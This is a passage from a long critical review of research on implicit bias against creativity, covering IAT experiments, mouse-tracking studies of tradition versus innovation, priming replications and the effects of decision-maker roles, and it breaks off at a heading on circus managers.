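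Katz and colleagues ran four studies of how readers judge people, not ideas. Readers who were given a short story about someone's creativity formed an implicit impression of that person as creative. This impression was distinct from liking the person, and it helped predict how readers intended to behave towards him or her, even after accounting for their explicit judgements. In the last study, readers judged an inventor whose new technology went into either a running shoe or a sex toy. According to Gies College of Business' *New research explores implicit biases of creativity* (2022), readers explicitly rated the sex-toy inventor as less creative but showed no difference on the implicit measure.

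In 2012, people spoke well of creativity while their implicit scores became less favourable. In the sex-toy study, people rated the inventor as less creative when the invention was less respectable, but the implicit measure found no difference. Goncalo suggests that people may find it awkward or risky to call someone in an embarrassing field creative, and gives the example of Toulouse-Lautrec, who painted prostitutes and alcoholics and was widely acclaimed only after his death. The implicit measure may have been too blunt to detect a difference, so the study doesn't prove that readers privately considered the inventors equally creative. It does show that a creativity rating can drop when the invention is the same and only its respectability changes.

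This makes the 2012 conclusion about recognition harder to defend, because the "one solution" group may have recognized the shoe's creativity and still been unwilling to rate it highly.

### What an IAT score predicts

Implicit bias can explain why organisations turn down creative ideas only if IAT scores predict what people do. Participants in the 2012 and 2017 experiments only filled in scales, so the best evidence on whether the scores predict behaviour comes from research on race, where psychologists have argued about this for more than a decade.

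To justify using an indirect test, Mueller and colleagues cite a 2009 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Greenwald and three co-authors. A rival meta-analysis in 2013, by Oswald, Mitchell and three others, estimated that IATs predict discrimination less well. Greenwald (2015) attributes most of the difference to the choice of studies. The 2009 review included only cases where theory predicted a link between attitude and behaviour, while the 2013 review also included a substantial minority of cases where it did not. His larger point is that even small effects matter, because they can affect very many people at once or the same person repeatedly.

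The critics answered in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that all the meta-analyses agree on the essentials, and that IAT scores explain "at most, small fractions of the variance" in discriminatory behaviour in the laboratory. They object that Greenwald's argument about accumulation extrapolates from controlled experiments to much noisier settings. The two sides are fairly close on the size of the correlations but disagree about how concerning a small correlation is.

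Researchers with opposing views later tried to settle the matter by designing a study together, an approach called adversarial collaboration. Their study, *On the relationship between indirect measures*, tested 2,114 white Americans on several indirect measures of racial attitudes, on direct questions, and on laboratory tasks that measure discrimination. The direct questions accounted for about 45 per cent of the differences in behaviour, and the indirect measures accounted for a further 2.5 per cent or so. People's own reports thus predicted behaviour much better, even on a subject where they have strong reasons to watch what they say.

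Some critics doubt that even the 2.5 per cent is evidence of a separate, implicit attitude. Feraco (2025), in *On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes*, argues that a single attitude could lie behind both the direct and the indirect measure. Each would then measure that attitude imperfectly, and using both would improve a prediction in the way that a second thermometer improves an estimate of the temperature. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) makes a similar argument, and adds that different indirect measures agree poorly with each other and that models with one underlying attitude often fit the data as well as models with two.

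How far this applies to creativity is uncertain. In the 2012 essay experiment, implicit bias was somewhat more strongly related to the shoe's rating than explicit bias was (−.33 against −.24). In 2017 the gap was wider (−.43 against −.08). These results favour the IAT over direct questions, the opposite of what the collaboration found for race. One reason may be that nearly everyone likes creativity in the abstract, so explicit ratings vary too little to predict much. In the uncertain groups of 2012, 95 per cent of people rated creativity above the neutral point. But a rating that someone gives minutes after the IAT, using the same vocabulary, is easier to predict than a decision about money or jobs. Neither paper links a creativity IAT score to such a decision.

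Research on prejudice also suggests a better test. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, by Axt, Buttrick and Feng, compared how well indirect tests predicted 250 outcomes across ten areas of prejudice, with more than 100,000 participants. The single-category IAT predicted them best. It has one target category instead of two, so a creativity version would ask people to sort creativity words with "good" or "bad" and leave out practicality. Researchers could use that version to find out whether uncertain people come to like creativity less.

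### The replication record

A direct replication repeats an experiment as closely as possible with new participants. The best ones are preregistered, meaning the researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect data, so they can't choose whichever analysis works. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2012 experiments. Mueller and colleagues mention one additional study of their own in the supplement to their article.

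The 2017 experiment is a conceptual replication, meaning that other researchers tested the same hypothesis with a different method. Its success is evidence for the hypothesis, since a chance result in the lottery experiment would be unlikely to recur in Korea with film clips. But researchers count a successful conceptual replication in favour of the original, while they can blame a failed one on the new method and may never publish it. Three positive results from small samples are therefore less reassuring than they would be if every attempt were on record.

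Public accounts state the finding much more firmly than the evidence supports. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is There A Hidden Bias Against Creativity?*, the press release for the 2012 article, said that people have a hidden bias and that when they feel uncertain they "cannot recognize the creative ideas" they want. It also mentioned that the researchers had first tested a group of students and found positive implicit and explicit associations with creativity. By April 2022, according to a passage quoted on a page at UMBC, a university in Maryland, the *New York Times* was saying that people subconsciously see creativity as "noxious and disruptive". The passage did not mention uncertainty, although the 2012 experiments found positive implicit associations with creativity in people who had not been made uncertain or afraid.

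A direct replication wouldn't be difficult. If the lottery's true effect is half as large as the first estimate, researchers would need about 290 participants, four times the original number, for a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. They could easily add a neutral essay and an ordinary shoe to the second experiment. The closest preregistered evidence so far comes from other researchers using a different measure. *The innovation bias* reports four mouse-tracking experiments in which people's hand movements leaned towards recent innovations and away from the familiar product.

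## Hand movements while choosing between familiar and creative options, 2024 to 2025

Those four experiments belong to a series that Moritz Reis, a psychologist at the University of Würzburg in Germany, published with several colleagues in 2024 and 2025. In the other studies of the series, people's hand movements leaned the opposite way, towards the familiar option. All of them use mouse tracking, where a bend in the cursor's path towards the unchosen option suggests attraction to it. Reis and his colleagues had no part in the 2012 and 2017 experiments, and they used neither the IAT nor its words, such as "cake" and "vomit", so their work is the closest available to an independent check.

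### Ordinary and unusual uses of everyday objects

In *Sticky tradition impedes selection of creative ideas* (2024), Reis and four co-authors report two experiments with 51 adults each. Participants saw an object with a traditional use and a creative use, and moved the cursor to one of them. For a spoon, the uses might be eating soup and planting seeds. Participants chose freely in the first experiment, while in the second the researchers told them which use to select. In both experiments, when people selected the creative use, the timing and shape of their movements showed a pull towards the traditional one.

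Each experiment makes up for a weakness in the other. People who choose freely may pick the creative use only for certain objects, so their creative and traditional movements may not be comparable. The second experiment avoids this problem by telling participants which use to pick, so everyone makes both kinds of movement. But because participants don't choose, it measures how hard they find it to follow an instruction, regardless of which use they would have preferred.

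Because every participant made both kinds of movement, the researchers report effects as d_z, the average difference between a person's two conditions divided by the standard deviation of those differences. *The innovation bias* puts the effect in this earlier work at d_z = 0.40 and calls it small, although the original article describes behaviour as "strongly biased" towards tradition. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d_z of 0.40 means about two in three people show the pull and the rest show the reverse. Readers can't compare d_z directly with the d values from the IAT experiments, because d_z also depends on how strongly participants' averages in the two conditions are correlated.

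Reis and his co-authors conclude that creative behaviour is difficult because people must come up with a new idea and then overcome a lasting pull towards old ones. Reis, Förster and colleagues presented the same experiments at a conference under the title *Sticky tradition impedes creative thinking*. The published article has a more modest title, which fits the experiments better because participants chose from uses already on the screen.

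### Repeated exposure and one's own ideas

If people avoid creative uses because they are unfamiliar, the pull towards traditional uses should weaken as the creative ones become familiar. Reis and Wilhelm Kunde tested this in *How to overcome biases against creativity* (2024). In their first study, 67 adults repeatedly chose between creative and traditional uses for objects, with either identical or conceptual repetitions. The pull towards the traditional use appeared with both kinds of repetition, and Reis later described it as stable even after people had seen the creative alternative several times.

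In the second study, 68 adults chose between uses that they had thought up themselves or been given by the researchers. Their hands still drifted toward the familiar option when the creative use was their own idea, but considerably less. Reis and Kunde infer that confidence in a creative solution matters more than familiarity with it. Someone who thinks of planting seeds with a spoon has presumably also decided that it would work.

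That is a reasonable guess, but confidence isn't the only difference between judging one's own ideas and judging other people's. A participant will recognize a use she wrote almost as soon as it appears, and she may be a little proud of it. Quick recognition alone could straighten the path of her hand. A better test of confidence would keep the ideas the same and change only the evidence that they work, for instance by showing half the participants a film of someone successfully planting seeds with a spoon.

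The repetition result is also limited, because a few more encounters with an odd use for a spoon in one session are very little compared with a lifetime of eating with one. The study shows that brief exposure doesn't remove the pull toward the familiar use, but it didn't test the effect of months of practice.

Making the creative option more appealing doesn't seem to remove the pull toward the familiar one either. In another 2024 study, Reis, Pfister and Kunde found the same pull even when the creative option had especially positive associations, which makes it harder to explain the hand's curved path as simple dislike.

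### Objects that nobody has used before

A hand might veer towards the ordinary use of a spoon for at least two reasons. People may react badly to anything labelled "creative", or they may have eaten with spoons so often that the word brings eating to mind first. The second reason resembles functional fixedness, which psychologists have studied since the 1940s, where people struggle to use a familiar object in an unfamiliar way even when that is the only way to solve a problem.

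Reis tried to separate the effect of the label from the effect of habit in a preregistered experiment with 156 adults. Half saw the names of real objects, and the other half saw made-up names such as "Driftron". Both groups saw the same uses, but for the made-up objects Reis labeled one use traditional and the other creative, and he varied between participants which use got which label. Participants had no habits involving the made-up objects, so any pull toward one option in that group could come only from its label.

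In each of the experiment's four blocks, participants first had 90 seconds to study three objects and their uses. They then made 30 selections, and a letter on the screen indicated each time whether to choose the traditional or the creative use. At the end of the block they identified which uses were traditional and which were creative, and Reis discarded any block where they made a mistake.

With real objects, people took longer to reach the creative use than the traditional one (d_z = 0.52), and their paths bent further towards the alternative (d_z = 0.60). With made-up objects, Reis found no reliable difference on either measure. When he compared the two groups directly, both effects were reliably stronger for real objects (p = .013 for timing, p = .001 for curvature). The label could still have a small effect, because with 78 people in the made-up-object group, a d_z of around 0.3 can't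 be ruled out.

Reis concludes that the pull comes from learned associations between objects and actions, and that the label "creative" isn't enough to produce it. The evidence about the label is fairly good, but the evidence for learned associations is weaker because the made-up objects removed more than habit. Both uses of a Driftron were equally new to the participants and equally likely to work, so the creative use was no longer the newer or less practical one. Someone who had no habits but disliked novelty would veer away from the creative use of a spoon, yet would have no reason to veer away from either use of a Driftron. Reis himself thinks doubts about practicality probably contribute.

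The task also became harder. People in the made-up group took longer to start moving and made more wrong selections on average (8.2 versus 4.9, a difference that could be due to chance). They were recalling a list they had just learned, while the other group could rely on what they knew about spoons. It is impossible to tell from the results whether this hid an effect of the label.

Reis used only words, and the pull still appeared for real objects. This strengthens the habit explanation, because pictures of objects, which the earlier experiments in the series had used, tend to produce stronger functional fixedness than words do.

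Nothing depended on the participants' choices, and he suggests that the label might matter in other settings. For example, he thinks staff at a company short of money may expect layoffs when they hear management announce a "creative solution". Mueller and colleagues were interested in people who feel uncertain, so the lack of a label effect among people with nothing at stake doesn't contradict them.

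Reis contrasts his result with earlier experiments on breaking rules, in which calling an action a rule violation was enough to bend people's movements towards the compliant option. He suggests that people learn to fear punishment for breaking rules, whereas departing from tradition usually just looks inappropriate. A 2026 article by Haberler, Pfister and Reis, listed on the University of Würzburg's *Dr. Moritz Reis* page, puts more weight on what the two have in common. Its title refers to "evidence for a shared cognitive basis" for the conflict in both.

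### New products that attract the hand

In *The innovation bias*, Reis, Yeun Joon Kim, Pfister and Kunde found that people were pulled towards innovative products over ordinary ones, although a habitual pull towards the ordinary use of a spoon might suggest the opposite. They used ten product categories, each with a historic, a contemporary and an innovative example. For transport these were a carriage, a car and a self-driving car. In a preliminary study with 60 people, they checked that the examples differed in innovativeness as intended.

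Four preregistered online experiments followed, with 68 people in each. Half of the trials paired the contemporary product with the historic one, and the other half paired it with the innovative one. At the start of each trial, participants declared whether they would select the traditional or the innovative product. The two products then appeared, and participants clicked on the one that matched their declaration as fast as they could. Each person completed 200 trials.

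The experiments differed in whether the screen named the product category, how the labels were worded, and whether the products appeared as pictures or words. The table's last two columns give the size of the pull, measured as the area between the cursor's path and a straight line.

| Experiment | Category named | Labels | Format | People analysed | Pull towards historic over contemporary (d_z) | Pull towards innovative over contemporary (d_z) |
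|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Traditional, innovative | Pictures | 61 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| 2 | Yes | Traditional, innovative | Pictures | 57 | 0.47 | 1.02 |
| 3 | Yes | Less innovative, more innovative | Pictures | 53 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 4 | Yes | Less innovative, more innovative | Words | 55 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

People who chose the conventional car veered towards the self-driving car more than people who chose the self-driving car veered towards the conventional one. This effect was about twice as large as in the first experiments on everyday objects, and it appeared under every change in the procedure. A d_z of 0.94 implies that roughly five people in six show it. Movement times were consistent with this, because people took longer to reach the contemporary product than the innovative one in all four experiments.

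The evidence for a pull towards historic products is weaker. The pull appeared in the curvature of hand movements in all four experiments, but in movement times in only one. In the other three, people reached the carriage and the car about equally fast.

Participants' selections also did not show a bias against creative products. In the second, third and fourth experiments, they selected the more innovative product more often, including when the pair was a carriage and a car. Their hands drifted towards the carriage even when they selected the car. It seems unlikely that they secretly wanted a carriage. The selections are hard to interpret, however, because participants committed to a choice before they saw the products. They were mostly choosing between the words "traditional" and "innovative", and "innovative" is the more flattering word.

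To keep the averages stable, the researchers dropped anyone with fewer than ten valid trials for either the innovative or the traditional object, which removed 46 of the 272 people they had recruited. Participants were free to declare the same intention every time, so this rule would have excluded anyone who nearly always chose the same kind of object. The analysis of hand movements may therefore leave out some of the people with the firmest preferences.

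### Why products might attract people when ideas don't

Reis and his co-authors attribute the difference to uncertainty. A creative idea is abstract, and nobody knows whether it will work. An innovation is a creative idea that someone has carried out, so it has already proved somewhat practical. Once the uncertainty is low enough, the possible benefits outweigh it and people are drawn to the new thing. They point to the earlier finding that people were also more drawn to their own ideas, perhaps because they were more confident those ideas would work. They advise innovators to expect rejection early on and to make an idea concrete as soon as possible.

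Uncertainty is unlikely to explain why people veer towards the carriage, according to the paper, because carriages and cars are both known to work. The paper draws instead on the idea that people like things that depart moderately from what they expect. Consumer researchers call this the moderate incongruity effect, in which liking rises with novelty and then falls. A product exactly like its rivals is dull, a slightly odd one arouses curiosity, and a very odd one is unpleasant because it violates too many expectations.

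Carriages and self-driving cars differ from ordinary cars in opposite directions, and people in the preliminary study rated the historic and innovative products as moderately typical of their categories. Moderate incongruity can therefore explain both pulls with one mechanism, which the uncertainty account can't. But moderate incongruity can explain the experiments on everyday objects only if planting seeds with a spoon is too odd to be attractive. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the oddness of the uses and the products on the same scale.

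The two accounts make different predictions when an option's novelty and stage of development vary separately. The table shows the pull predicted by the simplest form of each account.

| New option | If carrying out the idea matters | If moderate novelty matters |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly unusual, still only an idea | Towards the familiar option | Towards the new option |
| Slightly unusual, already on sale | Towards the new option | Towards the new option |
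| Very unusual, still only an idea | Towards the familiar option | Towards the familiar option |
| Very unusual, already on sale | Towards the new option | Towards the familiar option |

The accounts disagree about slightly unusual ideas and very unusual products. The existing experiments probably cover only the other two rows, with innovative products in the second and creative uses of objects in the third, where both accounts predict what the researchers found. Reis and his co-authors suggest varying the degree of novelty, and say that a pull that weakens as the options become more atypical would be strong evidence for moderate incongruity. Separately, they suggest following an innovation through its development, for example to the point where a first prototype exists. An experiment that varied both, describing the same products as sketches to some people and as already on sale to others,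 would cover the whole table. The researchers would also need to ask participants how sure they were that each product worked, because the original experiments didn't measure uncertainty.

The whole pattern may arise simply because the contemporary product is the only one whose label changes. A car is the innovative object next to a carriage and the traditional object next to a self-driving car, while the carriage is always traditional and the self-driving car is always innovative. A participant who has said she favors the innovative object can move straight to a self-driving car, but when she sees a car she has to check what it is paired with. If checking slows her down or bends the path of her hand, she will seem to be pulled away from the contemporary product in both kinds of trial, whether or not she finds the alternative attractive.

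The analysis controlled for differences between product categories, since a bitcoin differs from a credit card in more ways than innovativeness, and the results held. But the contemporary product changes its label in every category, so that control can't rule out this explanation. Researchers could easily test it by asking people to select the "smaller" or "larger" of two animals, pairing a dog with a mouse on some trials and with an elephant on others. If people's paths bend away from the dog each time, the bend has nothing to do with innovation. They could also keep the products and give each participant only one kind of pair, so that the car never changes its label.

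### What the curved path leaves open

Even a real pull towards the unchosen option doesn't necessarily mean that people prefer it. *The path of ambivalence* describes how competing evaluations strengthen and weaken while a person decides. An evaluation that dominates even briefly starts to activate the matching movement, which shows in the cursor's path. On this view, a bend in the path may reflect mixed feelings that the person then resolves. For example, a manager may hesitate over an original proposal and still fund it.

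The path also depends on the task. *Lost to translation* (Grage, Schoemann and colleagues, 2019) examines how the design of mouse-tracking experiments affects what researchers can infer about thought from movement. One danger is that a participant may hesitate before moving and then draw a straight line. In the product experiments, the time people took to start moving didn't depend on which product they selected, so there is no sign that they hesitated before moving instead.

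The relationship between the cursor results and the 2012 findings is less clear than citations suggest. Key presses and mouse movements can give similar results when the task is the same. Di Palma, Carioti and colleagues (2022), in *The biased hand*, found a similar pro-White bias when participants of Western European descent took a race IAT with keys and another with mouse movements. But Reis's tasks, unlike the IAT, contain no pleasant or unpleasant words, so they show which option people move toward most easily without showing whether they think well of it.

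The baseline results also conflict. *The innovation bias* cites the 2012 article for the claim that people are implicitly biased against creative ideas, especially when uncertain. But in that article, participants who were not made uncertain leaned towards creativity on the IAT. Reis's participants faced no lottery and watched no horror film, yet they leaned towards tradition when the options were uses for a spoon. Habit can explain this, since someone can feel warmly about creativity and still think of a spoon's usual use first. If habit is the explanation, the pull towards the traditional use isn't the bias that Mueller and colleagues described, and finding it repeatedly doesn't replicate their result.

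To test with this measure whether uncertainty turns people against creative ideas, researchers would have to make only some participants uncertain. None of the experiments in the series did this, although the lottery would be simple to add to the spoon task. If the theory is right, participants waiting for the draw should veer further towards the traditional use than the comparison group, and the effect should be smaller or absent when both groups choose between two equally ordinary uses.

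## Abstract thinking and the decision-maker's role

Jennifer Mueller, who led the 2012 experiments, later varied two other things about the judge while keeping the idea the same. In 2014, she and two co-authors changed how abstractly people were thinking before they rated an idea. In 2018, she and three others changed whether the judge was the decision-maker.

### Thinking about why and thinking about how

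Psychologists use the term construal level for how abstractly a person thinks of something. Thinking of backing up a computer as protecting your work is a high-level construal, and thinking of it as plugging in a drive and copying files is a low-level one. According to construal level theory, people tend to think of distant things in terms of their purpose and of nearby things in terms of practical details.

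Mueller, Wakslak and Krishnan (2014), in *Construing creativity*, predicted that people would rate creative ideas lower when thinking concretely. Earlier research had linked novelty with abstract thinking, so they expected a novel idea to fit an abstract mindset but not a concrete one. Because nobody can be certain that a new idea is good, judges might take this sense of fit as a clue to its quality, and a poor fit might feel like uncertainty about the idea.

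In their first experiment, 168 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated the nanotechnology running shoe from 2012. The researchers told some of them that its inventor lived far away and others that the inventor lived nearby. Participants rated how "creative", "unique", and "novel and useful" the shoe was, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. The main analysis leaves out 55 people who could not correctly say where the idea came from. The remaining 113 gave the shoe, on average, 6.14 out of 7 if told its inventor lived far away and 5.82 if told the inventor lived nearby (d = 0.37).

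The researchers excluded a third of the participants, which is a lot, but they also report the result for everyone, and the gap is the same size (6.03 against 5.71), so the exclusions did not create the effect. For the gap to stay the same, though, the people who got the question wrong must also have rated the faraway shoe higher, by nearly as much as the others did. That is odd if the inventor's distance changed the ratings. Distance may influence people who don't remember it, or the gap may have been partly luck, and fifty-five people are too few to tell which.

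In the second experiment, which used a more direct method, 82 people at a university laboratory wrote about backing up a computer, driving a car and getting dressed. Half wrote about why people do these things, and half wrote about how. All of them then rated four proposals for improving student life. In an earlier pilot study, 46 other people had rated two of the proposals as clearly more creative than the other two.

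| Proposal | Pilot rating | After writing about "how" | After writing about "why" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system that predicts how much a student will like a course | 5.07 | 5.00 | 5.57 |
| A day when students work on whatever they want | 4.82 | 4.17 | 4.86 |
| Lunches where IT staff share computer tips | 3.78 | 4.28 | 4.26 |
| Only vegan food in campus restaurants | 3.20 | 3.22 | 2.98 |

The "how" group rated the two creative proposals lower, by about half a standard deviation each, but ratings of the other two did not differ reliably. This suggests that writing about "how" did not simply make people harsher. The 2012 and 2017 experiments lacked this comparison.

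The proposals do not divide as neatly as the pilot suggests. In the main experiment, participants overall rated the IT lunches almost as creative as the free working day (4.26 against 4.50), and the "how" group rated the lunches slightly higher. Yet the exercise changed the rating of only one of them. The proposals also differ in more than novelty. A free working day raises obvious practical questions, such as who supervises it, while lunches with the IT staff raise hardly any. People who had just been thinking about how things are done may have reacted to these practical difficulties rather than to novelty. Separate ratings of novelty and usefulness would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not collect them.

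### Which group moved, and the part played by uncertainty

The third experiment added a control group, whose members rated an idea without doing any exercise first. All 73 students in the experiment rated the course recommendation system.

| Group | Creativity rating | Felt uncertainty about the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote about "why" | 5.37 | 3.42 |
| Wrote about "how" | 4.80 | 4.62 |
| No exercise | 5.72 | 3.54 |

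The "how" group differed reliably from both other groups, while the "why" group did not differ from the control group on either measure. Writing about "how" therefore seems to have lowered the ratings. The researchers suggest that reading about a novel idea may be enough to start people thinking abstractly, so that the control group was already doing so. They did not measure this, and they call it speculation.

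The control group also weakens Mueller and colleagues' practical advice to build a culture of asking "why" instead of "how" when people pitch creative ideas. On this evidence, asking "why" would work no better than an ordinary meeting. The "how" question in the experiment also differs from the ones people ask in a pitch meeting. The students wrote about how to get dressed, which has no bearing on a course recommendation system, so a lower rating afterwards looks like a bias. In a pitch meeting, people ask how the proposed product would work, and a company that stops asking will sometimes back things it can't build. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that, without expert ratings to compare with, they can't say whether abstract or concrete thinkers judged the ideas more accurately.

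Felt uncertainty explained about two-thirds of the difference in creativity ratings between the "why" and "how" groups in this experiment. The standardised gap shrank from 0.31 to 0.11 once the researchers took felt uncertainty into account. In the 2012 essay experiment, implicit bias explained an eighth of the difference. The mediation analysis leaves out the control group, so it rests on 49 people.

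Mueller used the same three questions to measure uncertainty in all of these experiments, but the results differed widely. In the 2012 essay experiment, the answers had practically no relation to the shoe's rating. In the 2014 distance experiment, the correlation was weak and not significant (−.15), and uncertainty did not explain the effect of distance. The correlation was substantial (−.42) only in the last experiment. The researchers argue that uncertainty matters more after people have thought about "how", because doubts about a new idea are mostly doubts about whether it will work.

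That is reasonable, but felt uncertainty may be partly a result of a low opinion of the idea, or another way of expressing that opinion. The questions cover whether the person is uncertain about the idea, whether its success is assured and whether it has potential. Someone who has formed a low opinion of an idea will naturally say that she doubts its potential.

### How far such exercises can be trusted

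The 2014 experiments depend on a frame of mind carrying over from one small task to an unrelated judgement. Psychologists call this priming, and other researchers have failed to reproduce several well-known priming results. One of those results came from a task very similar to the why and how exercise.

The original work came from the social psychologist Jens Förster (not Reis's co-author of the same surname). According to his theory, GLOMOsys, attending to the whole (global processing) broadens a person's thinking and makes it more creative, while attending to the parts (local processing) narrows it. In 2012, Förster and Markus Denzler reported twelve experiments supporting this theory in a paper that the journal has since retracted.

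Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues repeated the first of the twelve experiments in *Two Bayesian Tests of the GLOMOsys Model*. Participants saw large letters made up of small ones, such as an H built from little Ls. Over 48 trials, half the participants named the large letter and half named the small ones. All of them then rated how typical various words were of a category, such as "wheelchair" for "vehicle". If naming the large letters broadens people's thinking, the people who did so should rate unusual examples as more typical. The original paper treated these ratings as a measure of creativity.

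The researchers preregistered both experiments and reported their results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 1 favours neither hypothesis, and here a factor of 10 means the data are ten times more likely if the letter task has no effect than if it has one.

In the laboratory experiment, the 50 people who named large letters rated the odd examples 5.64 on average, on a scale from 0 to 9, and the 50 who named small letters rated them 5.35. The Bayes factor was 1.38, which is inconclusive. The researchers then repeated the experiment online. In their main analysis of 908 people, the averages were 4.70 and 4.67. The Bayes factor was 10.35 according to the results section and 10.84 according to the abstract, both strong evidence of no effect. The original effect was nearly one standard deviation, but the online results make an effect larger than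 about 0.15 standard deviations unlikely. Klauer and Singmann had also failed to replicate the original work.

Unlike the original researchers, Field and colleagues told participants explicitly whether to look at the large or the small letters. They also exceeded their planned maximum of 600 online participants, which they disclose and attribute to a high drop-out rate and software trouble. Other researchers have found that the spacing of the small letters affects which letter people notice first, so the task may be a poor way to change anyone's frame of mind.

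None of this tests the 2014 experiments directly. Those experiments had participants write about why people drive cars and rate a proposal's creativity, whereas the letter studies had them name letters and decide whether a wheelchair is a vehicle. If the letter task fails to make people think more broadly, its results don't show how broad thinking would affect their judgement of ideas.

The failed replications weaken the reasoning behind the 2014 prediction. *Construing creativity* doesn't cite the retracted paper, but it relies on several of Förster's other articles to link distance, abstract thinking and novelty. Defenders of GLOMOsys can point to other experiments that found similar effects with different methods, including one on distance and creative thinking that is also a source for the 2014 prediction. But Field and colleagues argue that conceptual replications alone are weak evidence.

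The 2014 results are also statistically fragile. The main test in each experiment had a p-value of about .04, just under the usual .05 threshold. Even if the true effects were exactly as large as reported, three experiments of these sizes would all reach significance only about one time in five. The comparison between the "how" group and the control group is firmer (p below .01), but it comes from a single experiment with about 25 people in each group. If writing about "how" really lowers ratings by half a standard deviation, a replication would need only 170 people to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting it.

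### Having the final say

In many organisations the people who rate ideas also decide which ones get money. *Reframing the decision-makers' dilemma* (Mueller, Melwani and colleagues, 2018) tested whether that responsibility changes which ideas people see as creative. In the first experiment, described in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Not seeing the good ideas* (2018), 154 undergraduates watched a video about making roofing materials from recycled babies' nappies. The researchers told some students that their verdict would decide whether the idea got funding in a campus competition, and told others that their opinions would be combined with other people's.

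The researchers also varied how popular the idea seemed. Some students learned that it had reached only 22 per cent of its target on Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money to new projects. Others learned that it had passed its target and had thousands of likes on Facebook. Students with the final say were more likely to mark the idea down if it had missed its target.

The proposed explanation is an economic mindset, a state in which people care most about accuracy, rationality and their own interests. People in this state are afraid of making a mistake. Since they can't be sure about a new idea, they rely on what others seem to think of it, and poor support counts heavily against it. Students with the final say showed more of this mindset on a questionnaire, but they answered it after making their decision. This weakens the evidence, because making a decision and having to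 justify it might itself lead people to describe their thinking as careful and rational.

The second study involved 84 employees of a multibillion-dollar corporation, from technical and administrative staff up to the chief executive. They rated the creativity of a "password pill", a tiny chip that runs on stomach acid and emits a signal that phones and computers can recognize, so that the user's body becomes the password. The researchers randomly described the pill as 94 per cent or 22 per cent funded on Kickstarter. They also coded employees' descriptions of their jobs for signs of an economic mindset. Employees who had spent more time in decision-making roles showed more signs of this mindset, and they rated the pill about 1.5 points lower out of 7 when it had little funding, but not when it had high funding.

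A difference of 1.5 points is large, about twice the essay's effect in the 2012 running shoe experiment. But the researchers could randomly assign only the funding figure, since the employees already had their jobs. People who seek out and keep decision-making roles may have been more cautious to begin with. The student experiment avoids this problem by assigning the role at random, but students deciding on one campus prize differ greatly from managers with a budget.

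Both results depend on signs that the ideas were unpopular, so they don't show that people in charge dislike new ideas in general. The research also didn't include an unpopular ordinary idea for comparison, such as a conventional roof tile that the public had refused to pay for.

The decision-makers were not obviously wrong to consider the funding figure. A project that raises 22 per cent of its target has failed to attract many buyers, and someone who is about to spend money should care about that, although Shimul Melwani, one of the researchers, calls such cues "fool's gold". Better evidence of a bias is the article's finding that ratings of the idea's usefulness were unrelated to the person's role, their mindset or the idea's popularity. If decision-makers had concluded from the funding figure that nobody needed the product, they should have rated it less useful, but they only rated it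 less creative. Like the readers who gave less credit to the inventor of a sex toy, they may have been reluctant to praise something that other people had turned down.

### Other tests of the role

Alexander Dennis's doctoral dissertation, *Putting the 'I' in Creativity Assessments* (2022), reports four online experiments in which Dennis tried to directly induce an economic frame of mind in people with management experience. Some participants described problems they had solved as managers by weighing costs and risks, others described problems they had solved creatively, and in most of the experiments a control group described their daily routines. They then rated a product idea for a sports company. The more novel idea was glasses that track a runner's distance and heart rate, and the less novel one was a wearable calorie counter. Trained coders had scored the two as equally useful.

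Dennis expected participants given the economic exercise to judge the novel idea more harshly, but found no reliable sign of this in any of the four experiments. In the second experiment, with 546 people, the effect was in the expected direction, but it was small (about 2 points on a creativity score from 1 to 49) and could easily be due to chance (p = .31).

This doesn't count heavily against the 2018 results, because the exercise hardly worked. In the second experiment, people who had written about costs and risks were only marginally more likely than the rest to say that they had approached the task as financially responsible managers (p = .052). The scenario also told every participant to imagine being the acting head of product development, so if the role alone is enough to bring on an economic mindset, the control group would have had one too. Nobody learned that the idea was unpopular,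 which was the condition under which the 2018 effect appeared. The dissertation's most consistent finding concerns a lasting trait. In all four experiments, managers who saw themselves as creative rated ideas as more creative.

*Do you see what I see* (2025), by Dirk Deichmann, Michela Beretta, Daan Stam and Lars Frederiksen, also supports an effect of the role. The study separated expertise from the authority to decide, which usually go together in organizations. In an experiment, 139 people with different levels of expertise judged scholarly ideas, some of them novel. Experts were better at recognizing the novel ideas and more likely to select them, while people in a decision-maker role were worse and less likely, respectively. The role also reduced experts' advantage in selecting novel ideas. Expertise and the role had the same opposing effects on selection in 11 months of data from a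 company's platform for employee ideas.

This goes further than the 2018 article, since the decision-maker role worked against novel ideas without any reported cue about their popularity. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where two of the researchers work, decision-makers pay more attention to risks and outside uncertainties. The researchers recommend that experts with little responsibility for the outcome first describe how novel each idea is, and that decision-makers then choose using those descriptions. This might help if decision-makers overlook novelty, but it could make things worse if they notice it and think it too risky.

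Frederiksen's university was also a partner in a project with results that partly disagree. *How Decision-Making Roles and Time Pressure Shape the Success of Product Innovation*, from the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions (NIM), describes an experiment with 400 innovation managers from large companies. The researchers had some managers think of themselves as "selectors", with high responsibility for a product's success, and others as "seekers", with low responsibility. The managers rated ideas taken from Kickstarter and then chose one of three.

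Without time pressure, selectors gave more weight to novelty in the early ratings than seekers did. Novelty seemed to matter less in the final choice. NIM's summary gives no figures and doesn't state whether selectors counted novelty for or against an idea, so the finding may not contradict the other studies. It does report that selectors were better than seekers at picking ideas with strong market potential, which is hard to reconcile with the view that responsibility simply makes people judge badly.

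The two projects also treat Kickstarter in opposite ways. Mueller and her co-authors in 2018 treated the funding figure as a social cue that misled decision-makers, while the Nuremberg team counted a choice as correct if the project later succeeded on Kickstarter. A manager who had marked the password pill down for its poor funding might have done well by the Nuremberg standard. The Nuremberg team also gave the task to 200 ordinary consumers, who were better than the innovation managers at picking the successful projects.

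## Circus managers, circus performers and the forecasting of new acts

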